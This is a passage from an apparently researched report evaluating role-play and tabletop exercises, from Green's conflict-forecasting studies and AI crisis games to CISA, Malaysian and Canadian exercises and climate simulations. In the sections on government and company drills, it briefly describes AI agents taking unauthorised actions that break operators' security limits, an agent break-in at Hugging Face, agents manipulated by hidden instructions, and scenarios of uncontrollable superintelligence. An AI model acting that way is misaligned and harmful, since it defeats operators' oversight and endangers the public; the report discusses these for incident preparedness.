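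One participant's comparison suggests that the length of the exercise may matter less than its organisers assume. The participant had also played The Endgame, which *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes as a three-round role-play for about 40 people. The Endgame took an hour and a half and the AI Futures game more than six hours, but the participant thought they had "maybe" taught about as much. In both games, the participant was frustrated that the referee had to rule quickly on players' more creative plans.

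This is one person's impression, and people are poor judges of how much they have learned. But if the impression is right, an organiser with six hours of officials' time might do better to run a short game four times, with different assumptions each time, so that the players can see which lessons hold across scenarios.

### Role-play against game theory

Because the AI Futures Project uses games to help it forecast, it matters whether people in a role-play decide as the real parties would. The best evidence comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who compared role-play with other methods on real conflicts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six, including a nurses' pay strike and a dispute between American football players and team owners. Each came with a written description and a list of possible decisions, one of which the parties had actually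 made. Three groups worked on them:

- People without special knowledge, mostly students, read the description and picked the likeliest decision.
- Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email, using whatever methods they liked.
- Role-players, also mostly students, each took one role and acted out the conflict with the others, often for 30 minutes to an hour. Whatever the group decided counted as its forecast.

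The role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided readers 28 per cent. Picking at random would have scored 27 per cent.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one of the original six, in which one side had been absent from the role-play. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for these eight conflicts.

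| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students and other novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Manufacturer wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company attempts a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers dispute an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
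| Employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The result surprises most people. Before seeing it, 77 academics, students, managers and others with an interest in conflicts expected game theorists to be right about 50 per cent of the time and novice role-players about 40 per cent. Conflict experts who used no formal method have done no better than the game theorists, getting about one forecast in three right. Experts who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45 per cent of the time.

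Green also pooled the role-plays of each conflict into one forecast per conflict, and seven of the eight forecasts were right. A single role-play is much less reliable and is wrong more than a third of the time.

### How strong is the evidence?

Critics had suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others, so Green added the three new cases, which were of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists improved to 39 per cent on the new cases, but the role-players scored 63 per cent.

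The game theorists may not have forecast as well as they could. Green emailed 558 people and received forecasts from only 21, who were unpaid and busy. But those who spent longer on the task were no more accurate, and neither were the more experienced ones. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the design favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage is probably larger. Armstrong isn't neutral, because he supplied four of the original six conflicts and the role-play results for them.

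A more serious limit is that Green's hundreds of forecasts cover only eight conflicts, so a single conflict can change the averages a lot. Dropping the one with the absent party cut the game theorists' score in the first study from 37 to 28 per cent, while the role-players' score fell only from 64 to 61. Role-play did beat game theory in all eight conflicts, which would happen by luck about one time in 256 if the methods were equally good. Green also ran the second study, which is the closest thing to a replication.

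On this evidence, role-play probably predicts decisions better than unaided judgement in conflicts like these. It also seems to work without expert players. In the steel company case, Green gave the leading roles in some groups to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers, and those groups did about as well as the others. This is consistent with the finding that students and military officers choose differently when asked what they would do about terrorism, because Green's students were playing someone else and had to deal with people who wanted something different.

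### From nurses to superintelligence

Armstrong explains these results by arguing that a method forecasts better the more realistically it represents the conflict. A student can play a nurse or a manager fairly realistically because the student has met both and has argued about money, but nobody has met a superintelligence. If realism is what makes role-play accurate, role-play should be least accurate about the AI, which is the most powerful actor in the AI Futures exercise.

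Green's role-players also had a much easier task. They forecast one decision from a list of three to six, and the list always contained the right answer. In a game about superintelligence, the decision that matters may be one that nobody has thought of. Each decision in the game also changes the situation for the next. If each of eight rounds had an independent 62 per cent chance of matching reality, the chance that all eight would match would be about 2 per cent (0.62⁸). A forecaster may not need every round to be right, but an early mistake can make the later rounds irrelevant.

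Much of what happens in the exercise depends on facts about technology rather than on decisions, such as whether an AI has good values, how persuasive it is and how quickly it improves. Role-play can't reveal these facts, however well participants play their parts. In Green's conflicts, the description supplied the facts, and only the parties' choices were unknown.

The AI Futures Project admits most of this. It calls its forecasting an "impossible task" and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war, though it says superhuman AI is an even larger departure from past cases. The group still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because it raises questions they would otherwise miss.

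Parts of the exercise do resemble the conflicts Green studied. When China steals an American company's model, the first people to respond are a president, a chief executive and a Chinese leader, whose interests are fairly familiar. The dispute between Iraq and Syria was closer to that situation than any of the pay disputes were, and role-players predicted its outcome correctly nine times out of ten. So these games are most likely to be informative about the early human decisions, especially if many groups play the same opening and the organisers count what they choose. The project has run the exercise more than 30 times but has published no such count.

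Decision-makers may also ignore a role-play that turns out to be right. *Role Playing* (2020) retells the journalist David Halberstam's account of how senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, which failed. In New Zealand, executives at the electricity company Contact Energy played the managers of rival generators to see how a new market would work. The players' behaviour differed so much from the executives' beliefs about the market that the executives ignored it. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future", as the company found out to its detriment. Advocates of role-play chose both stories, and companies that were right to ignore an exercise have less reason to mention it.

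## Exercises run by governments and AI companies to prepare for incidents

Contact Energy's executives could ignore their role-play because nobody had to turn it into a plan. An agency can make an exercise's lessons harder to ignore by running it while writing a plan, with people who would have to carry out that plan. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps public bodies and private companies defend their computer systems, did this with two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 and published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. This new plan is probably the clearest example of institutional uptake from an AI exercise.

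### CISA's exercises and playbook

In June 2024, CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for the first exercise. They spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, working through how their organisations would share information and respond together. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure organisations that were adopting AI.

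Information sharing is worth practising because one organisation will rarely have all the facts. If a water company's AI system starts to recommend dangerous settings, the company will see the bad advice, but the developer may know that other customers have the same problem, and an intelligence agency may recognise an attacker's methods. They will work out what happened much sooner if each organisation already knows whom to tell and what to share.

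CISA lists the aims of the exercises but not what went wrong in them, so outsiders can compare the aims with the playbook's contents but can't trace any part of it to a specific failure. Three of the four aims mention information sharing, which the playbook covers directly. When CISA announced the playbook, it said the document would guide partners on sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explain what the agency may do with the information it receives. CISA also wanted to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and to find weaknesses in industry and government response plans. If this work led to improvements, many would be in the companies' own plans, which are mostly private.

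The exercises also can't be credited with the playbook's existence, since CISA already had a draft by the second one, but they may have improved its contents. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, said that about 150 specialists who took part in the two exercises had shaped the playbook. That is plausible, though she was not a neutral judge of her agency's work. CISA could settle the matter by publishing the draft and noting which changes in the final version came from the second exercise.

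The playbook relies on companies to share information voluntarily, so a company that fears bad publicity or a lawsuit can keep an incident to itself. The European officials in RAND's FlowGPT sessions had a similar problem, because they knew only what the developer chose to tell them.

### Real incidents since the playbook

CISA has since responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their work, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). By November 2026, the victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

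These responses don't show that anyone used the playbook. Better evidence would be a company's account of following it during an incident, or a CISA count of the reports partners made under it.

The real intrusions also differed from the 2024 exercises, which concerned AI systems that organisations were using themselves. In the intrusions, the attackers used AI. CISA says the attackers' agents work faster and reach more targets, but use the same techniques to exploit the same weaknesses as before. If so, ordinary cybersecurity drills should still be useful, provided staff practise responding to many attacks at once. Lessons about whom to call should carry over too, but lessons about examining a faulty AI model may not.

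Little public evidence shows whether CISA has kept the playbook up to date. After the playbook's release, the agency's page on the exercises still said that CISA "will incorporate" their lessons into a playbook. The outdated page is weak evidence that CISA has neglected the playbook itself. But the playbook predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, which would give officials good reason to revise it.

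A more serious worry is that CISA may not be part of the White House's new AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of the task force have left the agency out. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. CISA may be contributing privately. If it isn't, the government could lose much of the value of the 2024 exercises even if every participant remembers them, because the people who practised with those operators won't be the ones coordinating with them.

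### Malaysia and the silent agencies

On 22 September 2025, the think tank ISIS Malaysia ran an exercise for policymakers, security agencies, regulators and business representatives, with support from the US Embassy and a member of Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* describes a simulated four-week campaign of attacks during a politically sensitive period. The crisis had three phases, starting with disinformation, moving on to cyber attacks that disrupted physical systems, and ending as a national emergency. Players read situation reports and advised ministers and agencies.

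The players adapted well to the scenario, but each agency mostly stayed within its own remit, even though the facilitators had told them at the start that they were welcome to coordinate. ISIS Malaysia suggests that players may have thought they should stick to their assigned roles, or that the agencies may have no working relationships or shared procedures.

The silence is weak evidence for the more worrying explanation, that the agencies lack working relationships. Suppose an observer initially thinks the agencies are equally likely to have these relationships or lack them. Suppose also that agencies without them stay silent in 90 per cent of exercises, while agencies with them stay silent in 60 per cent because the players are short of time or are being faithful to their roles. After seeing silence, the observer should raise the probability that the relationships are missing from 50 per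 cent to only 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

ISIS Malaysia's main recommendation, trust-building exercises between agencies, makes sense if the silence reflected how the agencies really deal with each other. If role-play caused it, a clearer briefing might have been enough. The organisers could easily have found out which it was by asking each player, before they went home, to name the person they would ring at each of the other agencies. They could also check how the same agencies behaved in the last real cyber attack. In a future exercise, they could include a problem that no agency has the powers to solve alone.

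A second finding has a similar weakness. ISIS Malaysia reports that players tended to react to each attack as it came and were unsure what should follow once they had started an investigation. But the organisers also admit that the situation reports couldn't be adapted to players' decisions. Players launched investigations in the first phase and dropped them in the second because the next report contained no results. Real officials might also have dropped an investigation that seemed to be producing nothing. The flaw doesn't affect one part of the finding, which is that participants asked whether the results of an investigation should go through the Attorney General's Chambers before Malaysia publicly blames anyone. A government would do well to answer that question before an attack.

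ISIS Malaysia also warns that disinformation and cyber attacks can spread within hours, while agencies typically take days or weeks to coordinate. This may well be true, but the exercise could hardly have measured it, since it simulated four weeks in less than a day.

Lack of time limited what players could learn. They became immersed only in the latter half of the second phase, so perhaps half of the exercise had passed before it felt real. The organisers recommend a full day next time. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also found that they couldn't shorten their game much, which suggests that senior people need a few hours to settle into a complicated crisis. RAND's two-hour exercises reduce this settling-in time somewhat by using a single committee and a world much like the present.

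An exercise can teach something false before play begins. In the opening speech, Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman, who heads the cyber defence division of Malaysia's armed forces, called the 2021 ransomware attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline "AI based". The attackers got in with a stolen password, and there is no good evidence that they used AI. The mistake could lead officials to the wrong remedy, because a ministry that wants to prevent a similar attack should start with its passwords.

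ISIS Malaysia reports no new plan, power or budget resulting from the exercise. It recommends building trust and setting clearer policy on what follows an investigation, perhaps with different officers for immediate response, investigation and internal resilience. It also proposes a "traffic light" system for judging when combined disinformation and cyber attacks threaten the national interest. Officials in RAND's European sessions also wanted thresholds, so the need seems to exist in more than one country. But institutions often record a lesson without acting on it, as they did with pandemic exercises before COVID-19.

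### Canada's scenario day

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long scenario workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They read a background paper beforehand and, instead of playing through a crisis, considered five possible states of AI in 2030.

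Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Today's abilities, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
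| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
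| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The choice of scenarios partly explains this finding. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five possible speeds of AI progress and three possible patterns of competition. With only two levels of control, that makes 30 combinations (5 × 3 × 2), from which the organisers picked five to illustrate neglected risks. Three of the five involve superintelligence. This is a sensible way to make officials consider dangers they would otherwise ignore, but it provides no evidence of how likely superintelligence is. The case for preparing has to rest on other evidence, such as the pace of AI progress, which Cass-Beggs and da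 Mota also cite.

The scenarios could help a government with limited money find policies that are useful in several futures. Better cyber defences, for example, would be valuable in all five, though they might not stop a superintelligence. A ban on developing uncontrollable systems matters most in the last scenario, but a government that waited until it was sure it was in that scenario would act too late.

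The suggested response to the three most dangerous scenarios is international cooperation, which Canada can't bring about alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. They want other countries to prepare agreements that the leading powers could join later if those powers refuse for now. Canadian officials can prepare such agreements, so this lesson is more practical for them than a general call for American and Chinese restraint.

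The workshop's documented result is a report published in 2026. Its other proposals include limits on AI in key military decisions and a worldwide bar on AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The proposals are addressed to governments in general, and the report presents its findings as preliminary. Stronger evidence of uptake would be a Canadian cabinet paper, budget line or negotiating position that cites the workshop. The report came out at least nine months after the workshop, which is a long time given its view that AGI could be only a year or two away.

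### AI companies' own war games

Companies can act on the lessons of an exercise much faster than governments can. A chief executive can order staff to shut down a model without waiting for a new law. So it would be useful to know what AI companies practise in their exercises, but they have published little about this.

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyber attack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people will have heard of these exercises from *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article published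 later the same day that draws on the Axios report.

The story became more dramatic as it was retold. Curi mentioned the Pentagon's war games to make the point that planning for disasters is common. Wilkins described the companies' sessions as essentially "Pentagon-style" war games, and the headline named only OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed much less. A spokesperson told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable, and did not mention a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither article describes roles, turns or adjudication, so the sessions could be anything from full wargames to meetings with slides.

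According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives expect no regulation to pass for now, but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Educating Congress might help, since members who understand AI should write better emergency laws. But the companies have a stake in those laws and may want lighter regulation than the public does. An exercise could therefore succeed at Kirkpatrick's level of results, by getting the companies the laws they want, without making anyone else safer.

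OpenAI's statement could cover exercises on stopping an incident as well as on handling the political reaction to it. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. If executives share that view, practicing how to contain an incident seems more urgent than practicing how to explain it.

### Drills for runaway agents

A week after those articles, three US agencies recommended such rehearsals. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST is the government's standards institute, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity. The document recommends that developers run drills and simulations covering how they would detect, stop, recover from and report an incident.

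The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's limits or security measures. The July break-in appears to fit this definition well. The definition also helps with a problem from Robot Insurgency, where players wanted to know whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intentional. Responders using the definition ask instead whether the operator or an attacker told the agent to do it. They may still struggle to answer, because someone could have manipulated the agent with hidden instructions, and the agencies would count what it then did as instructed behaviour.

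There is less agreement so far on how to rate an incident's severity. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to set clear criteria for how serious an incident is, but list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could practise for the same incident and disagree about whether it is an emergency.

A tabletop exercise can test only part of what the agencies recommend. It can reveal that nobody on the night shift has authority to stop a valuable training run, or that the security and legal teams each expect the other to call the government, but not whether the shutdown works. The agencies also want developers to decide in advance how they would respond to defined scenarios, and to have software enforce those decisions automatically. This makes sense when agents can act faster than a committee can meet, but testing the software requires a technical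 drill on real systems.

The agencies also define near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but didn't. These could improve exercises a great deal because, unlike invented scenarios, they really happened and come with a record of what the agents did and how long staff took to notice. A company could turn one into a drill, time how long a team takes to contain the agents, change its procedures, and run a different near-miss with another team a few months later. If the companies shared their near-misses, each could also practise on events its own staff had never seen.

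## The World Climate simulation: measuring what players learn

World Climate is a mock United Nations negotiation in which players can check their decisions against a computer model of the climate, much as a company that turns a near-miss into a drill can check its staff's decisions against a record of what happened. The evidence on what players learn is also much better than for the AI exercises, where it consists mostly of facilitators' and players' impressions.

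Sterman, Franck and colleagues first described the game in *WORLD CLIMATE* (2015), when global talks had failed to produce an agreement. They argued that many countries couldn't ratify a binding treaty anyway, because too few of their citizens supported cutting emissions. This helps explain why the game tries to motivate players as well as inform them. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played it between August 2015 and May 2018.

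### One round of negotiation

The main evaluation comes from Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*. In the sessions they studied, which lasted between an hour and a half and three hours, players formed six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. The facilitator plays a senior UN official and sets the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C by 2100. A round goes like this:

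1. Each delegation decides how its fossil fuel emissions will change up to 2100, what it will do about forests, and how much it will pay into a UN climate fund or ask from it.
2. The delegations bargain face to face, and then each announces its pledge in a short speech.
3. The facilitator enters the pledges into the model, C-ROADS, which shows the expected warming about a second later.
4. The players discuss the result and negotiate again.

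In the designers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short. Warming often comes out at about 3.3 °C, and players are surprised that their pledges achieved so little.

The facilitator explains the result by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. Emissions are the water from the tap, and the carbon dioxide that oceans and plants absorb is the water going down the drain. Emissions are about twice as large as removals. If removals stayed the same, cutting emissions by a quarter would only halve the speed at which the bath fills, and the level would keep rising until emissions had fallen by half. Many well-educated adults believe that holding emissions steady would stop the rise.

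### A model instead of a referee

C-ROADS is a simplified climate model that runs on a laptop, whereas the largest climate models take weeks on a supercomputer (Anthrodendum, *Role-playing urgency*, 2018). Its results closely match historical records since 1850 and the larger models' projections to 2100.

C-ROADS therefore calculates the same warming from the same pledges, whoever runs the session, whereas two facilitators of Intelligence Rising might rule differently on the same move. Players who distrust C-ROADS can change its assumptions, such as how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, and see whether their pledges still fail. The model is free online, so they can try again after the session.

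But the model covers only the physical side of the problem. It calculates what would happen if every country kept its pledge, not whether a parliament would ratify the deal or a later government would honour it. A group could leave believing that it had found a workable treaty when it had only found pledges that would be sufficient if kept.

### Before and after

Rooney-Varga and colleagues studied 39 sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 participants aged from 11 to over 75. Players answered questions shortly before the game and again afterwards, usually within minutes or days. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The effect size is the change divided by the typical spread of the answers. The researchers count 0.3 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

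| What the questions measured | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans are the main cause | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knowing the likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Every score rose, but not by much. The most impressive gain was on accumulation, the idea the session was built around, yet the share of players who answered correctly rose only from a third to a half.

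Players whose urgency and hope rose most also reported the largest rises in their intention to act, while gains in knowledge had no detectable link with intention. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that feelings motivate people more than facts do. They may be right, but all the answers come from the same forms, and an excited player may rate both urgency and intention higher. If the finding holds for AI, an exercise could make officials keener to act without making them better informed about what to do.

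### Who gained most

Players who began with the lowest urgency scores gained the most. The average in the bottom third rose from 0.59 to 0.69, a large effect, while the top third showed no significant change. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute the difference to a ceiling effect, since people who are already very worried can't become much more so.

Chance probably contributed too. Some people score low on a survey because they are in an odd mood or misread a question, and they tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between. The bottom third started 0.15 below the overall average of 0.74. If two surveys with no game between them had a correlation of 0.7, this group would be only about 0.105 below that average on the second survey (0.7 × 0.15), at roughly 0.64. That rise would account for almost half of their gain.

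The results by political outlook are less open to this objection, because the researchers didn't sort those players by their scores. Among American players who opposed government regulation of markets, the share who accepted that humans are the main cause of climate change rose from 65 to 82 per cent. Among those who favoured regulation, it rose from 86 to 91 per cent. The difference between the two groups after the game was not statistically significant, but the researchers ran 104 tests and set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so the remaining nine-point gap could easily be real. It is safer to conclude that sceptical players shifted at least as much as the others, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run an AI exercise for officials who doubt its premise.

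### Volunteers, missing forms and polite answers

People who choose to attend a climate game may already be looking for a reason to act. Rooney-Varga and colleagues dealt with this fairly well, because 44 per cent of their participants had to play the game as part of a course on something else. These participants showed gains similar to the volunteers'.

Missing surveys are a bigger worry, because only 42 per cent of participants supplied a usable pair. If everyone else had gained nothing, the average rise in urgency would have been about 0.02 instead of 0.05. That assumption is pessimistic, since sessions with high and low response rates had similar results.

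Some players may also give the answers they think the organisers want, since they know what a climate game is for and fill in the second form soon after it ends. Questions about intentions are the most vulnerable to this. The question about accumulation is much less so, because wanting to please doesn't help anyone work out whether carbon dioxide would keep rising. An evaluator of an AI exercise could likewise include problems that players can solve only if they have understood what the exercise is meant to teach.

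Evaluations of other climate games are often weaker. ClimarisQ is a free game for phones and browsers in which the player accepts or rejects policy proposals and loses if ecology, money or popularity falls to zero. In *ClimarisQ*, Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) report on 77 people who chose to answer a questionnaire after playing. These players rated the scientific content at about 4.4 out of 5, but most said the game had not substantially changed their everyday life. They were mostly educated adults who already knew about climate change, and the researchers did not test them before they played or ask how long they had played. Faranda and colleagues, who also designed the game, say they measured perceived learning, and the ratings are evidence of what Kirkpatrick calls reaction.

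More than two million people have taken part in *The Climate Fresk* workshop, yet *A call for robust evaluations of the impacts of serious games* describes the effects of such workshops as under-evaluated.

### Is a game better than a talk?

Creutzig and Kapmeier (2020) argue in *Engage, don't preach* that climate researchers fail to move people to act because they treat communication as one-way, and that active learning works better. They draw on theory and on evidence from serious games. Kapmeier also co-wrote the World Climate evaluation, which can't show that the game was better than a lecture because it had no group that heard a lecture instead.

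A talk can shift people's answers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The event lasted about an hour and involved no game, only a short talk, a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

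Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could jump 20 points when a few of them moved up by one range.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. If an AI exercise produces a large shift among ministers who are new to the subject, their inexperience might therefore be the main reason.

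The audience also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares consider consistent with people updating their beliefs. But people can become more confident in a new belief without having better grounds for it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend, and that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to report a higher risk.

The Harvard event shows that a rise between two surveys is not evidence for role-play in particular, though it isn't a comparison group for any game because its audience, subject and questions were different. If RAND or the AI Futures Project found that players took AGI more seriously after a session, an hour of talking might have had the same effect and taken less of officials' time.

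### Taking the game apart

*Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection* (Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler, 2024) tested a climate model without the role-play. It used En-ROADS, a related model in which users adjust nearly thirty settings, such as a carbon price. The researchers randomly assigned students at a German distance-learning university to spend eight minutes either trying to limit warming to 1.5 °C with the model or studying screenshots of a solution, and analysed data from 249 people.

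The groups didn't differ detectably in urgency, concern or motivation to act, although the motivation questions came from the World Climate survey. One possible explanation is that the negotiation, not the model, affects World Climate's players. Eight minutes may also be too short. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, so it might well have missed gains as small as World Climate's.

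Using the model did change which policies people thought effective, though not always sensibly. Compared with the screenshot group, they rated carbon pricing higher and taxes on fossil fuels lower, even though a carbon price is largely a tax on fossil fuels. They may have learned how the settings on the screen behave rather than how the policies work. They were also more likely to pick carbon dioxide removal as the most powerful measure. Landmann and colleagues consider this a false belief, because current technology removes very little, and suggest that frustration with the small effects of the other measures may have caused it. Players can draw false lessons even from a tested model, so someone still has to ask them what they concluded.

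Researchers can also isolate what a game contributes by giving the comparison group a different game. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* did this in Britain with an interactive story about the climate. In the climate game, 72 per cent of players imagined their future selves, compared with 49 per cent in the placebo game. The climate players also felt more empathy, guilt, anxiety and helplessness. The placebo rules out the possibility that any game would have had these effects, but not that a good article would have.

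*A pilot randomised controlled trial* comes closer to the comparison that AI exercises need. One group attends an hour-long discussion of climate change, calculates its carbon footprint and then plays *Ma Terre en 180 minutes*, a French game for groups of five. The other group follows a programme to raise awareness of carbon footprints. The researchers compare what people in the two groups do afterwards.

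### A randomised workshop and the weeks after it

The strongest test so far is of a different game, the French workshop 2tonnes. Students start from their own carbon footprints and, over three hours and eight rounds, choose personal or collective measures to cut emissions. A simulation shows how much each choice achieves. Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues studied 1,845 students in 167 workshops at ten universities that had made the workshop compulsory (*Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions*, 2026).

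Everyone had to attend, so the researchers randomised when students took the survey rather than who attended. Students in 82 workshops answered just before the session, and students in the other 85 answered just after. Nobody answered the same questions twice that day, so an earlier survey couldn't have influenced anyone's answers. Compulsory attendance also largely removes the bias that comes from studying volunteers.

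Support for each of three costly policies rose by about 7 percentage points. Support for a tax that would double the price of beef, for example, rose from 34 to about 41 per cent. The increase seems to come mainly from a stronger belief that the policies would work.

The researchers also entered students in a €100 lottery and asked whether they would give part of any winnings to a climate charity. They found no evidence that the workshop made students more willing to donate. This is a reason not to assume that stated opinions predict behaviour. The students' support for a beef tax may still have been sincere, since someone can favour a tax on everybody without wanting to donate alone.

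The gains seemed to persist six weeks later, but only 18 per cent of the students replied, and by then the comparison group had also taken the workshop. Bradley and colleagues say only that the effects may last.

Other ways of changing people's minds about climate have had mixed results over time. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes two studies in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism about climate change. About 36 per cent of the effect remained after a month in one study, but it disappeared within two weeks in the other. A survey at the end of an AI governance exercise therefore probably measures the effect at its strongest.

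According to the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative, researchers interviewed twelve students between two weeks and nine months after they had played World Climate. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* reports that the students described taking action themselves and urging others to act, and that they found the game more engaging than lectures. But the researchers had invited only the 39 students whose sense of urgency had risen most, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many players go on to act, though they are useful for understanding how the game might lead someone to do so.

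### Officials as players

According to Anthrodendum, World Climate's players have included President Obama's climate team. But the 2018 evaluation mostly covers students and teachers, and lists none of its 39 sessions as being for government officials. Its results may not carry over to professional negotiators. They probably know more at the start, and they take instructions from a minister regardless of how they feel afterward.

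*Developing a policy game intervention to enhance collaboration in public health policymaking* describes In2Action, a one-day role-play for people who make local policy on physical activity in three European countries. Over about six hours, the players draw up an implementation plan for their own local policy. An evaluator could check a year later how much of the plan the authority had carried out. World Climate doesn't produce a plan that can be checked this way, because its players draft a treaty for countries that most of them don't represent in real life.

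### Where AI has no C-ROADS

An evaluator can mark a World Climate player wrong for saying that steady emissions would stop carbon dioxide from rising. The Harvard audience's answers can't be marked this way because nobody knows the true risk. The audience moved towards the truth if the risk is 90 per cent, but away from it if the risk is 5 per cent. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent, though that question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development.

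AI timelines raise the same difficulty. Even *AI 2027*'s forecasters disagreed by several years about when to expect AGI, so an exercise that leaves every player expecting the earliest date has taught them one forecaster's view. This would look like a success in a before-and-after survey, and a comparison group would only confirm that the exercise had caused the change.

Some lessons about AI have right answers, such as which agency can order a company to stop a training run. Evaluators could even test beliefs about the pace of AI by asking players and a comparison group to forecast specific events over the following year and then scoring the forecasts.

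Designers could let players change a game's assumptions about questions that nobody can settle yet, as C-ROADS does. A team that has just recommended a policy could replay the last turn with AI progressing half as fast, or with a rival two years further behind. If the team still wants the policy, an official has some reason to support it without first deciding which forecaster to believe.

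## A game against biased judgement: testing decisions outside the game

Errors of reasoning are easier to identify than errors in predicting when AGI will arrive, which nobody can yet check. An official who has a theory about a cyber attack and reads only the reports that support it is making a mistake, even if the theory turns out to be true. In the 2010s, a research programme for the US intelligence agencies paid for video games that teach people to avoid such mistakes. Researchers later gave students who had played one of these games a business problem that seemed unrelated to it. Their study comes closer to a test of far transfer than any published evaluation of an AI exercise.

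### Six errors and a missing neighbour

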